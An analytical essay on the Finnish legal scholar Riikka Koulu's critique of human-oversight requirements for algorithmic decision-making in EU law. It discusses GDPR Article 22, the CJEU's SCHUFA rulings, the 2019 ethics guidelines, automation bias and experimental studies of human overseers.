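# Riikka Koulu on what legal human oversight of AI can achieve

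## Koulu's question and the EU rules she started from

In AI law, human oversight is the requirement that a person be able to supervise an automated system and correct, override or stop it. Riikka Koulu, a Finnish scholar of law and society, doubts that this requirement can do what European policymakers expect of it. She argues that people supervise automated systems badly, as decades of research on how people work with machines have shown. Lawmakers favour oversight anyway because it is easy to write into a statute and to verify afterwards. She thinks it protects people's rights only if someone works out what would make it meaningful, and in 2020 she found little guidance on that in EU policy.

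The University of Helsinki lists Koulu as associate professor of the social and legal implications of AI, a post she has held since February 2023, and as director of its Legal Tech Lab, which studies law, technology and society. She came to the subject from procedural law, the rules on how courts and authorities must reach decisions. According to her profile page at HIIG, a Berlin research institute, her 2016 doctorate dealt with technology in dispute resolution and with what justifies the use of force when private platforms enforce their own outcomes.

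Koulu sets out most of her view in two articles she wrote alone. In April 2020 Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, compared three EU policy documents on AI with the research on human supervision of machines. In December Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, asked what a human being contributes to a legal decision. Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024), in *User accounts*, took a narrower subject, the words "user" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, and concluded that this vocabulary mostly leaves citizens out. Ida Koivisto has also written on human control with Sebastian Schwemer, in the Verfassungsblog post *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). The post's outlook is similar to Koulu's, and it cites a then forthcoming text by Koulu and Koivisto, but its arguments are not Koulu's.

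### Why legal decisions

Koulu writes about algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the use of software to prepare or make decisions about people. The term covers uses as varied as recruitment, credit scoring and the ranking of search results. She focuses on decisions by courts and public authorities, such as whether a person gets a social benefit, a family needs child protection services, or an immigrant receives refugee status or citizenship.

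She separates these cases from the rest because the law already protects the people involved. A court or an authority must follow procedural safeguards, which are required steps meant to protect the people a decision affects, such as hearing a person before ruling against them. Its decision is enforceable, and people expect it to be consistent with the rest of the legal system. An asylum seeker whom a program wrongly rejects has more to lose than someone who gets poor search results, and needs a way to be heard and have the mistake corrected. Koulu asks whether the existing safeguards still provide this when software does part of the work. She treats human oversight as a possible safeguard and judges it by the same standard.

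When Koulu wrote, most research on algorithms and law was about bias. The news outlet ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to assess defendants' risk of reoffending, gave higher scores to racialised defendants than to white ones. Koulu accepted that such harms were real and asked whether the proposed remedy, putting a person in charge of the system, would help.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

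The European Union had already given one answer in its *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR deals with automated decisions.

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule covers a program that refuses a housing benefit without anyone looking at the claim, but usually not one that picks which advertisement to show, because that choice has little effect on the person.

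Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, where EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. (Paragraph 4 narrows all three for sensitive data, such as data about health.)

Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not mention decisions authorised by statute, the exception that a benefits office or an immigration authority would normally rely on. However, Recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists human intervention among the suitable safeguards, and the regulators' guidance treats it as a minimum for these decisions too. Koulu likewise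 describes it as the minimum standard for the exceptions generally. But in public administration, the field she cares about most, the details of the right depend heavily on national legislation.

The word "solely" causes more trouble. If any human involvement took a decision outside Article 22, an authority could avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every file. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators, said in its 2018 guidance that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be meaningful, and Koulu picks out the regulators' test for this, which is that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The regulators added that the overseer should consider all the relevant data, and that the organisation should record how far people take part and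 at what stage.

The regulators had in mind a failure commonly called rubber-stamping, in which a person approves a system's output without examining it, so the human step changes nothing. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of including the term in binding EU law. Automation bias and rubber-stamping can occur separately. A caseworker with two minutes per file may rubber-stamp outputs without trusting the software, while a conscientious colleague who reads every page may still give the software's answer too much weight.

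The 2018 test is easy to apply to a clerk who has no power to disagree, but harder to apply to a qualified official who has that power and hardly ever uses it. The regulators gave the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, and they counted such decisions as solely automated. But to show that an official fits that description, someone has to look at what the official does with the files, because a job description and a log of approvals are not enough to establish this.

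### What the Court of Justice has added

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up Article 22 in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its partner lenders made the actual decisions.

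If that defence had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score whose calculation it had never seen. The administrative court in Wiesbaden pointed out this gap when it referred the case to Luxembourg. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU set three conditions for Article 22(1): there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the score. Producing a score therefore counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

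The presence of bank staff did not prevent this result. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and infers that people at the banks were following the scores. The Court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the individual invokes it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, highlights that part of the ruling, which matches the regulators' 2018 reading.

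The judgment helps with Koulu's question up to a point. It makes the test how much the score influences the outcome, so an organisation gains little by adding a person who merely passes the score along. But because the Court treated the scoring itself as the "decision", it did not have to say what a bank employee must do for a refusal to count as human. Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a matter of degree, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, because staff may be following the score blindly or the score may usually be right. The dispute also concerned private credit. A benefits office that uses a risk score raises the same issue, but it acts under a statute and exercises public power.

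A later ruling, case C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, concerns the explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court had to decide what counts as "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and how to reconcile the right to that information with trade secrets, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* summarises. A company that believes its algorithm is a trade secret must give the material to the competent authority or court, which then balances the competing rights (discussed in Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*). The ruling makes it easier for a person to contest a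 decision but does not set a standard for the employee who handles the complaint.

In a Verfassungsblog post, Schwemer and Koivisto say it is still unclear why human intervention under Article 22 has a legitimating effect. A person's presence might make someone accountable or be largely symbolic. The GDPR may also change. *Brillen Rottler*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, discusses the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the regulation. The EU's data protection bodies gave a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026.

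### The 2019 ethics guidelines

Koulu's other starting point is the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, set up by the European Commission, released a draft in December 2018 and published the final version in April 2019 after a consultation. Koulu reproduces the passage on oversight, in which the group presents oversight as a way to keep AI systems from eroding people's autonomy or doing other harm, and describes three forms of it.

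- **Human in the loop** means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In a benefits office, an official could step into each claim. The group itself conceded that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- **Human on the loop** means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors its operation. The official would watch how the system handles claims in general, without necessarily touching any one of them.
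- **Human in command** means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and can decide when and how to use it. The office could drop the system altogether, set how much discretion its staff keep (the room to weigh the circumstances of a particular case), or make sure that they can override an output.

Koulu treats these as degrees of oversight, running from step-by-step control to general monitoring. That order is right for individual decisions, but it reverses for the choice of whether to use the system at all, since only the person in command has express authority to decide against it. Someone who checks every file may have no say in whether the software should be used.

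The group also said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it requires. An office that cannot have an official look at each claim should therefore test the software more thoroughly before using it. To the group's credit, this rule shows that the experts did not expect oversight to be enough on its own, whatever impression the surrounding language gives (Koulu's April article is largely about that language). The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate how much oversight a person can really exercise, and an organisation that overestimates this will test too little.

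The group added a list of questions for practitioners. The questions cover how far humans are involved, who the overseer is, and when and with what tools that person can intervene. They also cover a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation.

### Why guidelines mattered before there was a law

Koulu was interested in how voluntary guidelines affect later legislation. She agreed with critics, who had already dismissed many such documents as "ethics washing", that they had little power to regulate anyone. But guidelines from a body like the EU carry the institution's authority regardless of how well they are reasoned, and they provide the first description of the problem and what would solve it. Legislators tend to adopt those concepts later.

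The early steps support her view. In April 2019, the Commission adopted the expert group's recommendations on oversight almost word for word in a communication that made human agency and oversight the first of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In February 2020, its White Paper on AI listed oversight among the possible binding requirements for high-risk uses. Koulu cites one of its examples, from her own field, in which a system might process social security applications but only a human could reject one.

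Koulu thought the time to object to a human oversight requirement was before it became law. While oversight is still a policy idea, anyone can ask whether people can do the job. Once a statute requires it, the argument in court is about compliance, for instance whether the overseer had the necessary authority or looked at the file in time. A lawyer who argues that the requirement itself rests on a mistake about human abilities is raising a question a court cannot answer. Koulu calls this translation of a political concept into binding law juridification, and warned that it would leave little room for fundamental criticism of oversight.

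Part of this has come true. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, and Schwemer and Koivisto trace a connection from the Act's preamble back to the expert group's principles. The warning about criticism looks too strong, at least for the drafting stage, because the Act addresses one of the main findings against human supervisors. As Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, it requires providers, the bodies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to enable awareness of automation bias.

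## April 2020: why people supervise machines badly and why EU policy relied on them

In the first half of *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu reviews research by engineers and psychologists on how to divide work between people and machines. In the second half, she finds few signs that EU policy used their results and tries to explain why.

### From the Fitts list to the ironies of automation

The idea of a human in the loop grew out of post-war American work on aviation safety. Engineers who wanted to reduce human error had to decide which tasks to automate and which to leave to people. In 1951 Paul Fitts, a psychologist and former US Air Force officer, edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that set out this division in eleven statements. On the Fitts list, people are better at perception, judgment, improvisation and long-term memory, while machines are better at speed,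 power, computation, repetition, short-term memory and doing several things at once. The list is also known as HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at".

Koulu thinks the list described the machines of 1951 well enough. She objects to the human/machine dichotomy, the lasting assumption that one can cleanly separate human tasks from machine tasks and put the human in charge. In the Apollo programme, human control also became a political matter. The historian David Mindell, whom she cites, describes keeping astronauts visibly in command as a considered technical philosophy that also served as propaganda, because it set a self-reliant American hero against a supposedly over-automated Soviet rival.

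By the 1980s designers were talking about "human-centred design" instead. Koulu doubts that much had changed, since everyone kept citing Fitts, if only to criticise him. That is weak evidence, because a researcher can cite his list in order to reject it.

The more damaging work was Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. People do both badly, because watching is dull and taking over is hard, especially for someone who no longer does the routine work that maintains the skill. Koulu adds automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop responding to them.

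Bainbridge expected people to stay in the control room, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Koulu mentions this only in a footnote, but she later raises a similar suspicion about why the human is there.

The sociologist Charles Perrow (Koulu's article calls him John) criticized the habit of blaming accidents on human error. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one quickly spreads to others. Neither simple design choices nor a more vigilant supervisor would remove the risk.

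Most of this evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms, and some from hospitals, while Koulu's subject is courts and public offices. An official reviewing a benefits claim can telephone the claimant and does not have to recover from an emergency in seconds. Boredom, fading skills and deference to the software probably carry over to such work, but the sudden handover of control mostly does not. Koulu does not say which findings transfer, and concludes in general terms that the scope for human control is "relatively narrow in practice".

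### Reading policy backwards

For the second half she borrows a method from the political scientist Carol Bacchi called "What's the Problem Represented to be?", or WPR. It dates from Bacchi's 1999 book *Women, Policy and Politics*, according to *A critical explanation of uses of Carol Bacchi's WPR approach*. The analyst starts with a proposed solution and works back to the problem it assumes. Bacchi (2016), in *Problematizations in health policy*, gives the example of a government that offers women training so that more of them reach positions of influence, which implies that the obstacle is women's lack of training. The analyst then asks what this view of the problem takes for granted, how it came about, what it leaves out and what effects it has. Finally, analysts ask the same questions about their own proposals.

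Koulu starts from human oversight as the proposed solution and asks what problem with AI it is meant to solve. She examines the European Commission's 2018 AI strategy and two documents from April 2019, the expert group's guidelines and the Commission communication based on them.

She finds that the drafters presented AI as the actor. In the strategy, AI systems "display intelligent behaviour", analyse their environment and take actions, and AI technologies need data to improve. These sentences don't mention the people who collect the data, choose the method or decide to buy the system. The expert group warned that AI systems might manipulate, deceive and herd people. The Commission also compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which makes it seem to arrive on its own, although companies build it and organisations choose to use it. When the technology is presented as the source of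 the threat, a human who restrains it looks like the natural remedy, and the developers and deploying organisations are easy to overlook.

The strategy also considered a narrow range of legal remedies. It dealt with product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It left out competition law, which could influence how companies develop AI, as well as administrative and procedural law, which already protect people against bad official decisions.

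The EU policy documents describe the overseer only in abstract terms. Koulu finds no discussion of whether overseers can do the job, what expertise they need or when they should intervene. The expert group's checklist left these questions to the organisations themselves. The drafters also did not discuss work that a person and a system do jointly, where it is hard to say who decided what. Only the 2019 communication mentions human-machine interaction, and only in its conclusions.

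Koulu's point about the missing overseer is stronger than her point about grammar. People write that a system needs data much as they say that a car needs petrol, without implying that the machine has agency. The expert group also mentioned the people responsible, in a passage Koulu quotes, which said that AI systems "and the human beings behind them" must be worthy of trust. A reader can check for the gap in the description of the overseer without interpreting tone, by looking at whether the documents set out skills and criteria.

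### Purpose or effect

Koulu then asks why policymakers relied on oversight, given what researchers knew. She reasons that either they had false beliefs about what people can do, or the emphasis on human control serves some purpose other than actual control, and she leans towards the second explanation. Lawyers have traditionally tied the justification of a decision to a human decision-maker, even where an organisation's internal routines really produced it. With a person in the loop, an automated decision can still be presented as a human's decision, whether or not that person controls anything. Koulu first raises this as a question, but a page later she states outright that the policy documents use human control to justify more automation.

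If that is a claim about what the drafters intended, three published texts are not enough to establish it. Koulu would need drafts, minutes or interviews, and she uses none. The texts could be explained equally well by overconfidence in human abilities, or by drafters who knew oversight was weak and wanted it as one safeguard among several. The second explanation would fit the expert group's rule that less oversight calls for more testing. The method doesn't help here either. Bacchi says explicitly that a policy can represent a problem in a particular way without the government intending it, and Koulu reproduces the passage in a footnote.

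In the guidelines, the expert group worried that people who distrust AI would not use it, and that society would then lose the benefits. Winning acceptance was therefore a declared aim of the guidelines as a whole. This gives Koulu's suspicion some support, though it does not show that the group wanted oversight for the sake of acceptance.

The claim about effect is easier to support, though with evidence from outside her article. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved. They assume that this person can explain the result, consider individual circumstances or answer for a mistake. Even a symbolic role can make the process feel more familiar. Whatever the drafters intended, a claimant may therefore trust a rejection more because an official signed it,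 even if the official changed nothing.

People can accept a decision that nobody has properly justified, so acceptance is not the same as legitimacy in the lawyer's sense. Koulu allows that the wish for human involvement may express a sound idea, that a legal decision has to be justified to people as well as computed.

### Who takes the blame

Koulu also worries about the overseers themselves, a concern she takes from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of the technology, at the expense of a nearby person who had little control over the system.

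One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water in the secondary cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not replace it, because a worker had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they decided there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted.

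Newspapers blamed human error, and Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse. But the designers had built a control room that gave them wrong information. The managers had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money, and had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the plane's computers handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. Everyone on board died four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

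Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane, but American news reports still focused on the crew. Elish explains that the certification rules also put the focus on the crew. They treated the autopilot as working correctly so long as it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. They did not cover failures in the interaction between the two, so under these rules the pilots were the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

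Many writers on AI worry about a different problem, the responsibility gap. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a situation in which it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility to anyone. Koulu does not use the term in either of her 2020 articles. Suppose a program misreads a claimant's income and a caseworker approves the rejection. There is a responsibility gap if the developer blames the agency's data, the agency blames the developer, and the caseworker could not have known about the error. If the agency disciplines the caseworker because her name is on the letter, she has become a moral crumple zone.

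A responsibility gap and a crumple zone can occur together, because Elish thinks operators absorb blame where accountability is unclear. They call for different remedies, though. A legislator who fears a responsibility gap may want to name a human overseer for every system, so that someone always answers for it. But if the overseer has little real control, the appointment creates a crumple zone.

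Elish's work does not establish how often this happens in public offices. She studied how the press and the public assign blame, mainly in the United States, and explicitly excluded legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. A software fault caused it to deliver massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that no dose had been delivered, and the press blamed the computer. Koulu would need evidence of how courts and employers treat officials to show that oversight rules expose them to unfair legal blame, but her article offers none.

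### Do overseers catch errors?

Koulu's whole argument depends on the premise that people supervise automated systems badly. She ran no experiment, but writes in her abstract that earlier researchers had "undeniably demonstrated" the shortcomings of human control. That is too strong, because so much of that research comes from aviation and industrial control.

Green's broader review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), first circulated in 2021, covered 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Green compared what the policies required people to do with the experimental evidence, and concluded that the vast majority of the research suggested people could not reliably do any of it. Like Koulu, he thought such policies legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors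 shift the blame onto low-level staff. His review covers only people who judge a particular output when the algorithm produces it, so it is not evidence against oversight by an official who can reject the whole system.

Results from later experiments are more mixed. The largest test with professionals comes from the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2023), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan, in twelve pairs. 460 participants decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI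 they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. On their own they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants often overrode the advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Because their overrides partly reflected their own preferences, they did not cancel out the AI's bias.

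The pay scheme may have contributed. Participants earned money when their chosen applicants performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so following the biased one was profitable, as it might also be in a real bank. When the full report came out in January 2025, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination and called for an integrated system of checks.

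Other experimenters measured mistakes of fact. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. Both rates are low, and the gap suggests that the choice of overseer matters. But the experiment did not measure how often people miss a problem that the system fails to flag, which is the harder part of an overseer's job.

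Beck (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI, according to the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The effect of extra work is a concern for a benefits office, where approving a recommendation usually takes one click and rejecting it means writing reasons.

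In a smaller study, a better interface helped. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, participants showed significantly less bias by sex and by ethnicity than when they decided alone, but they were only marginally fairer than with the AI advice without the chart. A warning on the screen can therefore change how people decide, but because the researchers generated the bias figures at random, the study leaves open whether people would catch the faults of a real system.

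Nearly all of this evidence comes from the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the literature consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A participant who assesses twelve pairs of applicants may not behave like an official in the third year of the same job. Even so, the results fit the account in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube and colleagues, 2026), in which effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them and whether the available interventions work.

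Koulu's premise holds in a weaker form. Overseers often fail, sometimes by trusting the system too much and sometimes by overriding it for bad reasons, and how often they fail depends on their training, their workload and what the screen shows them. Her complaint about the unspecified overseer therefore matters more than her general pessimism, because the EU drafters did not specify the conditions that seem to determine whether oversight works.

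### What Koulu proposed

Koulu's own proposals take up less than a page. She says that the WPR method is meant to produce tools for criticism, not alternative policy recommendations. Her conclusion still makes two suggestions. If lawmakers regulate, she wants accountability rules that do not place unrealistic expectations on operators, and "more rigorous interaction design", meaning more careful work on how the person and the system exchange information and share the task. She does not say what such a design would look like. Elsewhere in the article she mentions Marco Almada's idea of "contestability by design", in which developers build a person's rights to intervention and challenge into the system from the start.

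Koulu also wants lawyers to look beyond human control and examine, field by field, whether existing administrative and procedural safeguards can deal with the problems AI creates, and how well those safeguards work. She only said where to look, but Green later proposed a specific procedure. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and could not start using it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Koulu wrote that the alternative to an easily enacted right to oversight was a "grueling" public argument about technology and power, and she suspected that policymakers needed this argument.

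## December 2020: oversight as an empty procedure and the loss of discretion

By December Koulu had a newer policy document to work with. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission gave four examples of what oversight of a high-risk AI system could look like:

- A person approves the output before it takes effect, as with the social security claims that only a human could reject.
- A person can review the output afterwards. Software could turn down a credit card application, provided that someone could look at it again.
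- A person monitors the system while it runs and can shut it off, for instance with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build limits into the system. A driverless car might have to stop operating in low visibility, when its sensors become less reliable.

Koulu slightly misdescribes the last example as a car that hands control to a human in certain situations, when the car actually stops by itself. Such a car needs no overseer at that moment, whereas a sudden handover is the kind of task Bainbridge thought people did badly.

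Koulu objects that the policy leaves open "what needs to happen between the AI system and the human overseer" for anyone to be protected. It does not specify whether an official under the approval model must read the whole file or only the summary on the screen, or whether someone who reviews a decision afterwards must start afresh or only check the software's answer. Koulu thinks the drafters assumed that human presence protects people, partly because Article 22 of the GDPR had already treated it as a safeguard.

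This criticism is a little harsh, since the list appeared in a consultation paper and was explicitly non-exhaustive. But Koulu also noticed that EU policy concentrated on checks before a system goes into use, while the law usually protects people after something has gone wrong. Oversight was the main protection proposed for that later stage, so it mattered that nobody had said how it would work.

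### A record that someone pressed the button

Koulu explains the appeal of oversight partly on practical grounds. Courts and public offices already rely on human decisions, so lawyers have to rethink very little when a rule adds a human approver. Developers can easily build the approval step, which is a screen with a button. The system also logs the click, so anyone can later confirm that a person was in the loop. Koulu fears that a requirement so easy to verify will become a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone.

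In an invented example, a benefits office runs 10,000 claims through a program, which gets 500 of them wrong. Officials review every decision before it goes out and correct 100 of the errors. The log is complete, with a name and time for every review. Yet 400 people still receive a wrong decision, and the error rate has fallen only from 5% to 4%.

The reviews helped the 100 claimants whose decisions the officials corrected. But the log would look the same if the program had made only 100 errors and the officials had caught them all. To find out whether the officials missed any errors, the office would have to recheck a random sample of the files they approved. Of those 9,900 decisions, 400 are wrong, so carefully rechecking 500 of them should reveal about 20 errors.

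Without such a check, the office depends on claimants to complain. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes later research in which Koulu and a colleague read the statements that organisations and authorities had submitted on Finland's draft law on automated decisions. They found the citizen's point of view conspicuously absent, even though the authorities would be relying on citizens to report mistakes. People who don't understand how a decision came about may not know that they have anything to complain about. (And a claimant whom the program overpaid has little reason to.)

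### What a human being adds

To say when oversight is meaningful, Koulu must explain what people contribute to legal decisions. She names discretion and what she calls the encounter, and spends most of the article on discretion.

Legislators cannot foresee every case. An official with some discretion can avoid an absurd result, and a judge who decides an unforeseen case may set a precedent that updates the law. Discretion also lets decision-makers act arbitrarily, so the law restrains it through publicity, personal responsibility and sanctions for abuse. The law also protects discretion through the independence of judges. Koulu draws on the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy's idea that some apparent inefficiencies of court procedure are useful because pauses give the judge time to think, though a designer might see them only as delays and remove them.

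The encounter is the meeting between the person affected and the person who decides. Koulu relies here on the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, whose research on procedural justice found that people feel heard when they can speak their mind. She returned to the subject four years later in *In Search of Living Law* (Koulu 2024), where the test is how easily people can say something and whether they can tell that it got a reaction. A judge can nod or ask a follow-up question, a written decision can refer back to an argument, and a website can display a message confirming that it received a statement. The website's message seems a weak reaction, since a claimant learns only that the statement arrived. Koulu does not insist on meetings in person, because people's preferences differ, but she worries that screens isolate the people who use them.

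According to Koulu, written reasons show the losing side that the judge considered its arguments, and they let others check how the judge used discretion. The reasons have to reflect what the person said, so general clauses aren't enough. This suggests that written reasons are a better test of oversight than the log. An official who can explain why the program's answer is right for this claimant has probably looked at the file. The test is weaker now than it was in 2020, though, because a language model can write a paragraph that refers to the claimant's letter and sounds considered. An office that relied on written reasons would also need to know whether the official or a language model wrote them.

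### From the caseworker to the designer

Suppose a rule lets an office cut the benefit of anyone who misses an appointment without good reason. When a claimant mentions a cancelled bus, a caseworker decides whether that counts. If the office automates the rule, system designers and the legal experts who work with them decide which reasons count long before the claim arrives. The claimant then picks a reason from a menu, and the caseworker no longer makes the real choice. Koulu calls this a type of "non-decision making".

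She supports this with older research on computers in organisations. Kenneth Laudon, who studied American public administration in the 1970s, found that systems tended to serve cost savings, central control and surveillance of staff when an outside authority set their objectives, and to improve the quality of internal work when the organisation set them itself. In 1988 Shoshana Zuboff described how automation broke skilled work into fragments and weakened employees' sense of control. Koulu infers that judges and officials might lose control in the same way. This is reasonable, but neither study was about judges, and Laudon's results suggest that much depends on who sets the system's objectives.

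Koulu adds that turning officials into overseers could speed up the loss of discretion if oversight became rubber-stamping. It is easy to imagine how this would happen. Officials who used to form their own view of a claim would instead respond to the software's output. After a few years, managers might see no reason to keep staff who can decide a claim from scratch.

Koulu sometimes writes that discretion is diminishing and sometimes that it is moving away from the front line, which are different complaints. Whoever wrote the menu of acceptable reasons also exercised discretion, over thousands of people at once and without hearing from any of them. But the menu applies to everyone alike, and a court could inspect it more easily than a caseworker's mood, which nobody can inspect. Her argument is therefore stronger against design choices that nobody can see or challenge than against moving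 discretion away from the front line.

Koulu acknowledges that statutes, decrees, internal guidelines and office habits limited what officials could decide long before automation, especially in public administration. In many routine cases, she writes, "the human is already out of the loop", because courts and agencies apply standard solutions that require no discretion. She cites Dory Reiling, a specialist in court technology, who pointed out that Dutch courts resolve most civil cases in writing, without the hearing people imagine. Koulu argues that discretion and the encounter become decisive in exceptional circumstances that the routine does not fit.

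But someone then has to notice that a case is exceptional. Finnish law has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2023, according to a University of Oslo notice for a talk by Ida Koivisto. It excludes decisions that need case-by-case discretion, and authorities must identify those types of decision in advance. This protects people whose whole category of case is difficult, but it does less for someone with an unusual problem in an easy category, such as a claimant whose income is correctly recorded but whose partner controls the money. A program that checks only the income figure will treat her claim as routine, and an overseer who sees the same figure may do the same.

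### Automating the function instead of the task

Koulu advises developers to automate the objectives and functions behind human tasks instead of the tasks themselves. Procedural law developed around things people do, such as sending letters, holding hearings and signing decisions. Organisations tend to copy these steps into software without asking what they were for.

She gives no worked example, but the duty to hear a claimant can serve as one. The task is to send a letter inviting comments and to file the reply, which software can do perfectly even if nobody reads the reply. The function is to make sure the decision takes account of what the claimant knows. To automate that function, developers might have the system show the claimant which facts it used, let her correct them, and hold back the decision until the office has dealt with the correction. Likewise, in oversight, clicking "approve"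 is the task and catching wrong decisions is the function. In the invented benefits office, the software helped reviewers click "approve", but nobody measured whether they caught wrong decisions.

Following the advice requires knowing what the functions are. Koulu admits that this takes a deep understanding of legal decision-making, including everyday practice that no statute describes. If Rouvroy is right about pauses, nobody intended some of these functions, and a project team working from the statute would miss them. Koivisto and Koulu (2020) raised a related problem in Finnish administrative law in *How to Digitalise Good Administration?*. When offices automate, they wrote, legal certainty and other principles of administration become questions of technical as well as legal design.

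### Koivisto's objection

Koivisto, a professor of public law at Helsinki and Koulu's co-author on that article, has since developed a criticism that bears on Koulu's position. In an April 2026 lecture, which Leiden University's *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026) summarises, she argued that European technology law has created "new humans", whose authority comes only from not being machines. Older public law gave power to judges and civil servants, who held an office and had training for it, whereas the new rules simply call for "human oversight" or "human intervention".

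Koivisto sees "naïve human exceptionalism" behind these rules, the unargued belief that people apply the law better than machines do. She points out that the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, but nobody has a right not to be subject to a human one, although officials get tired and have biases. Public administration has also long tried to make officials more like machines. Max Weber's ideal bureaucrat, for example, worked without anger or passion. Koivisto therefore proposes to treat software, officials' work and even their habits of mind as "legal technologies", or ways of producing legal decisions, so that lawyers could compare them without assuming which is better.

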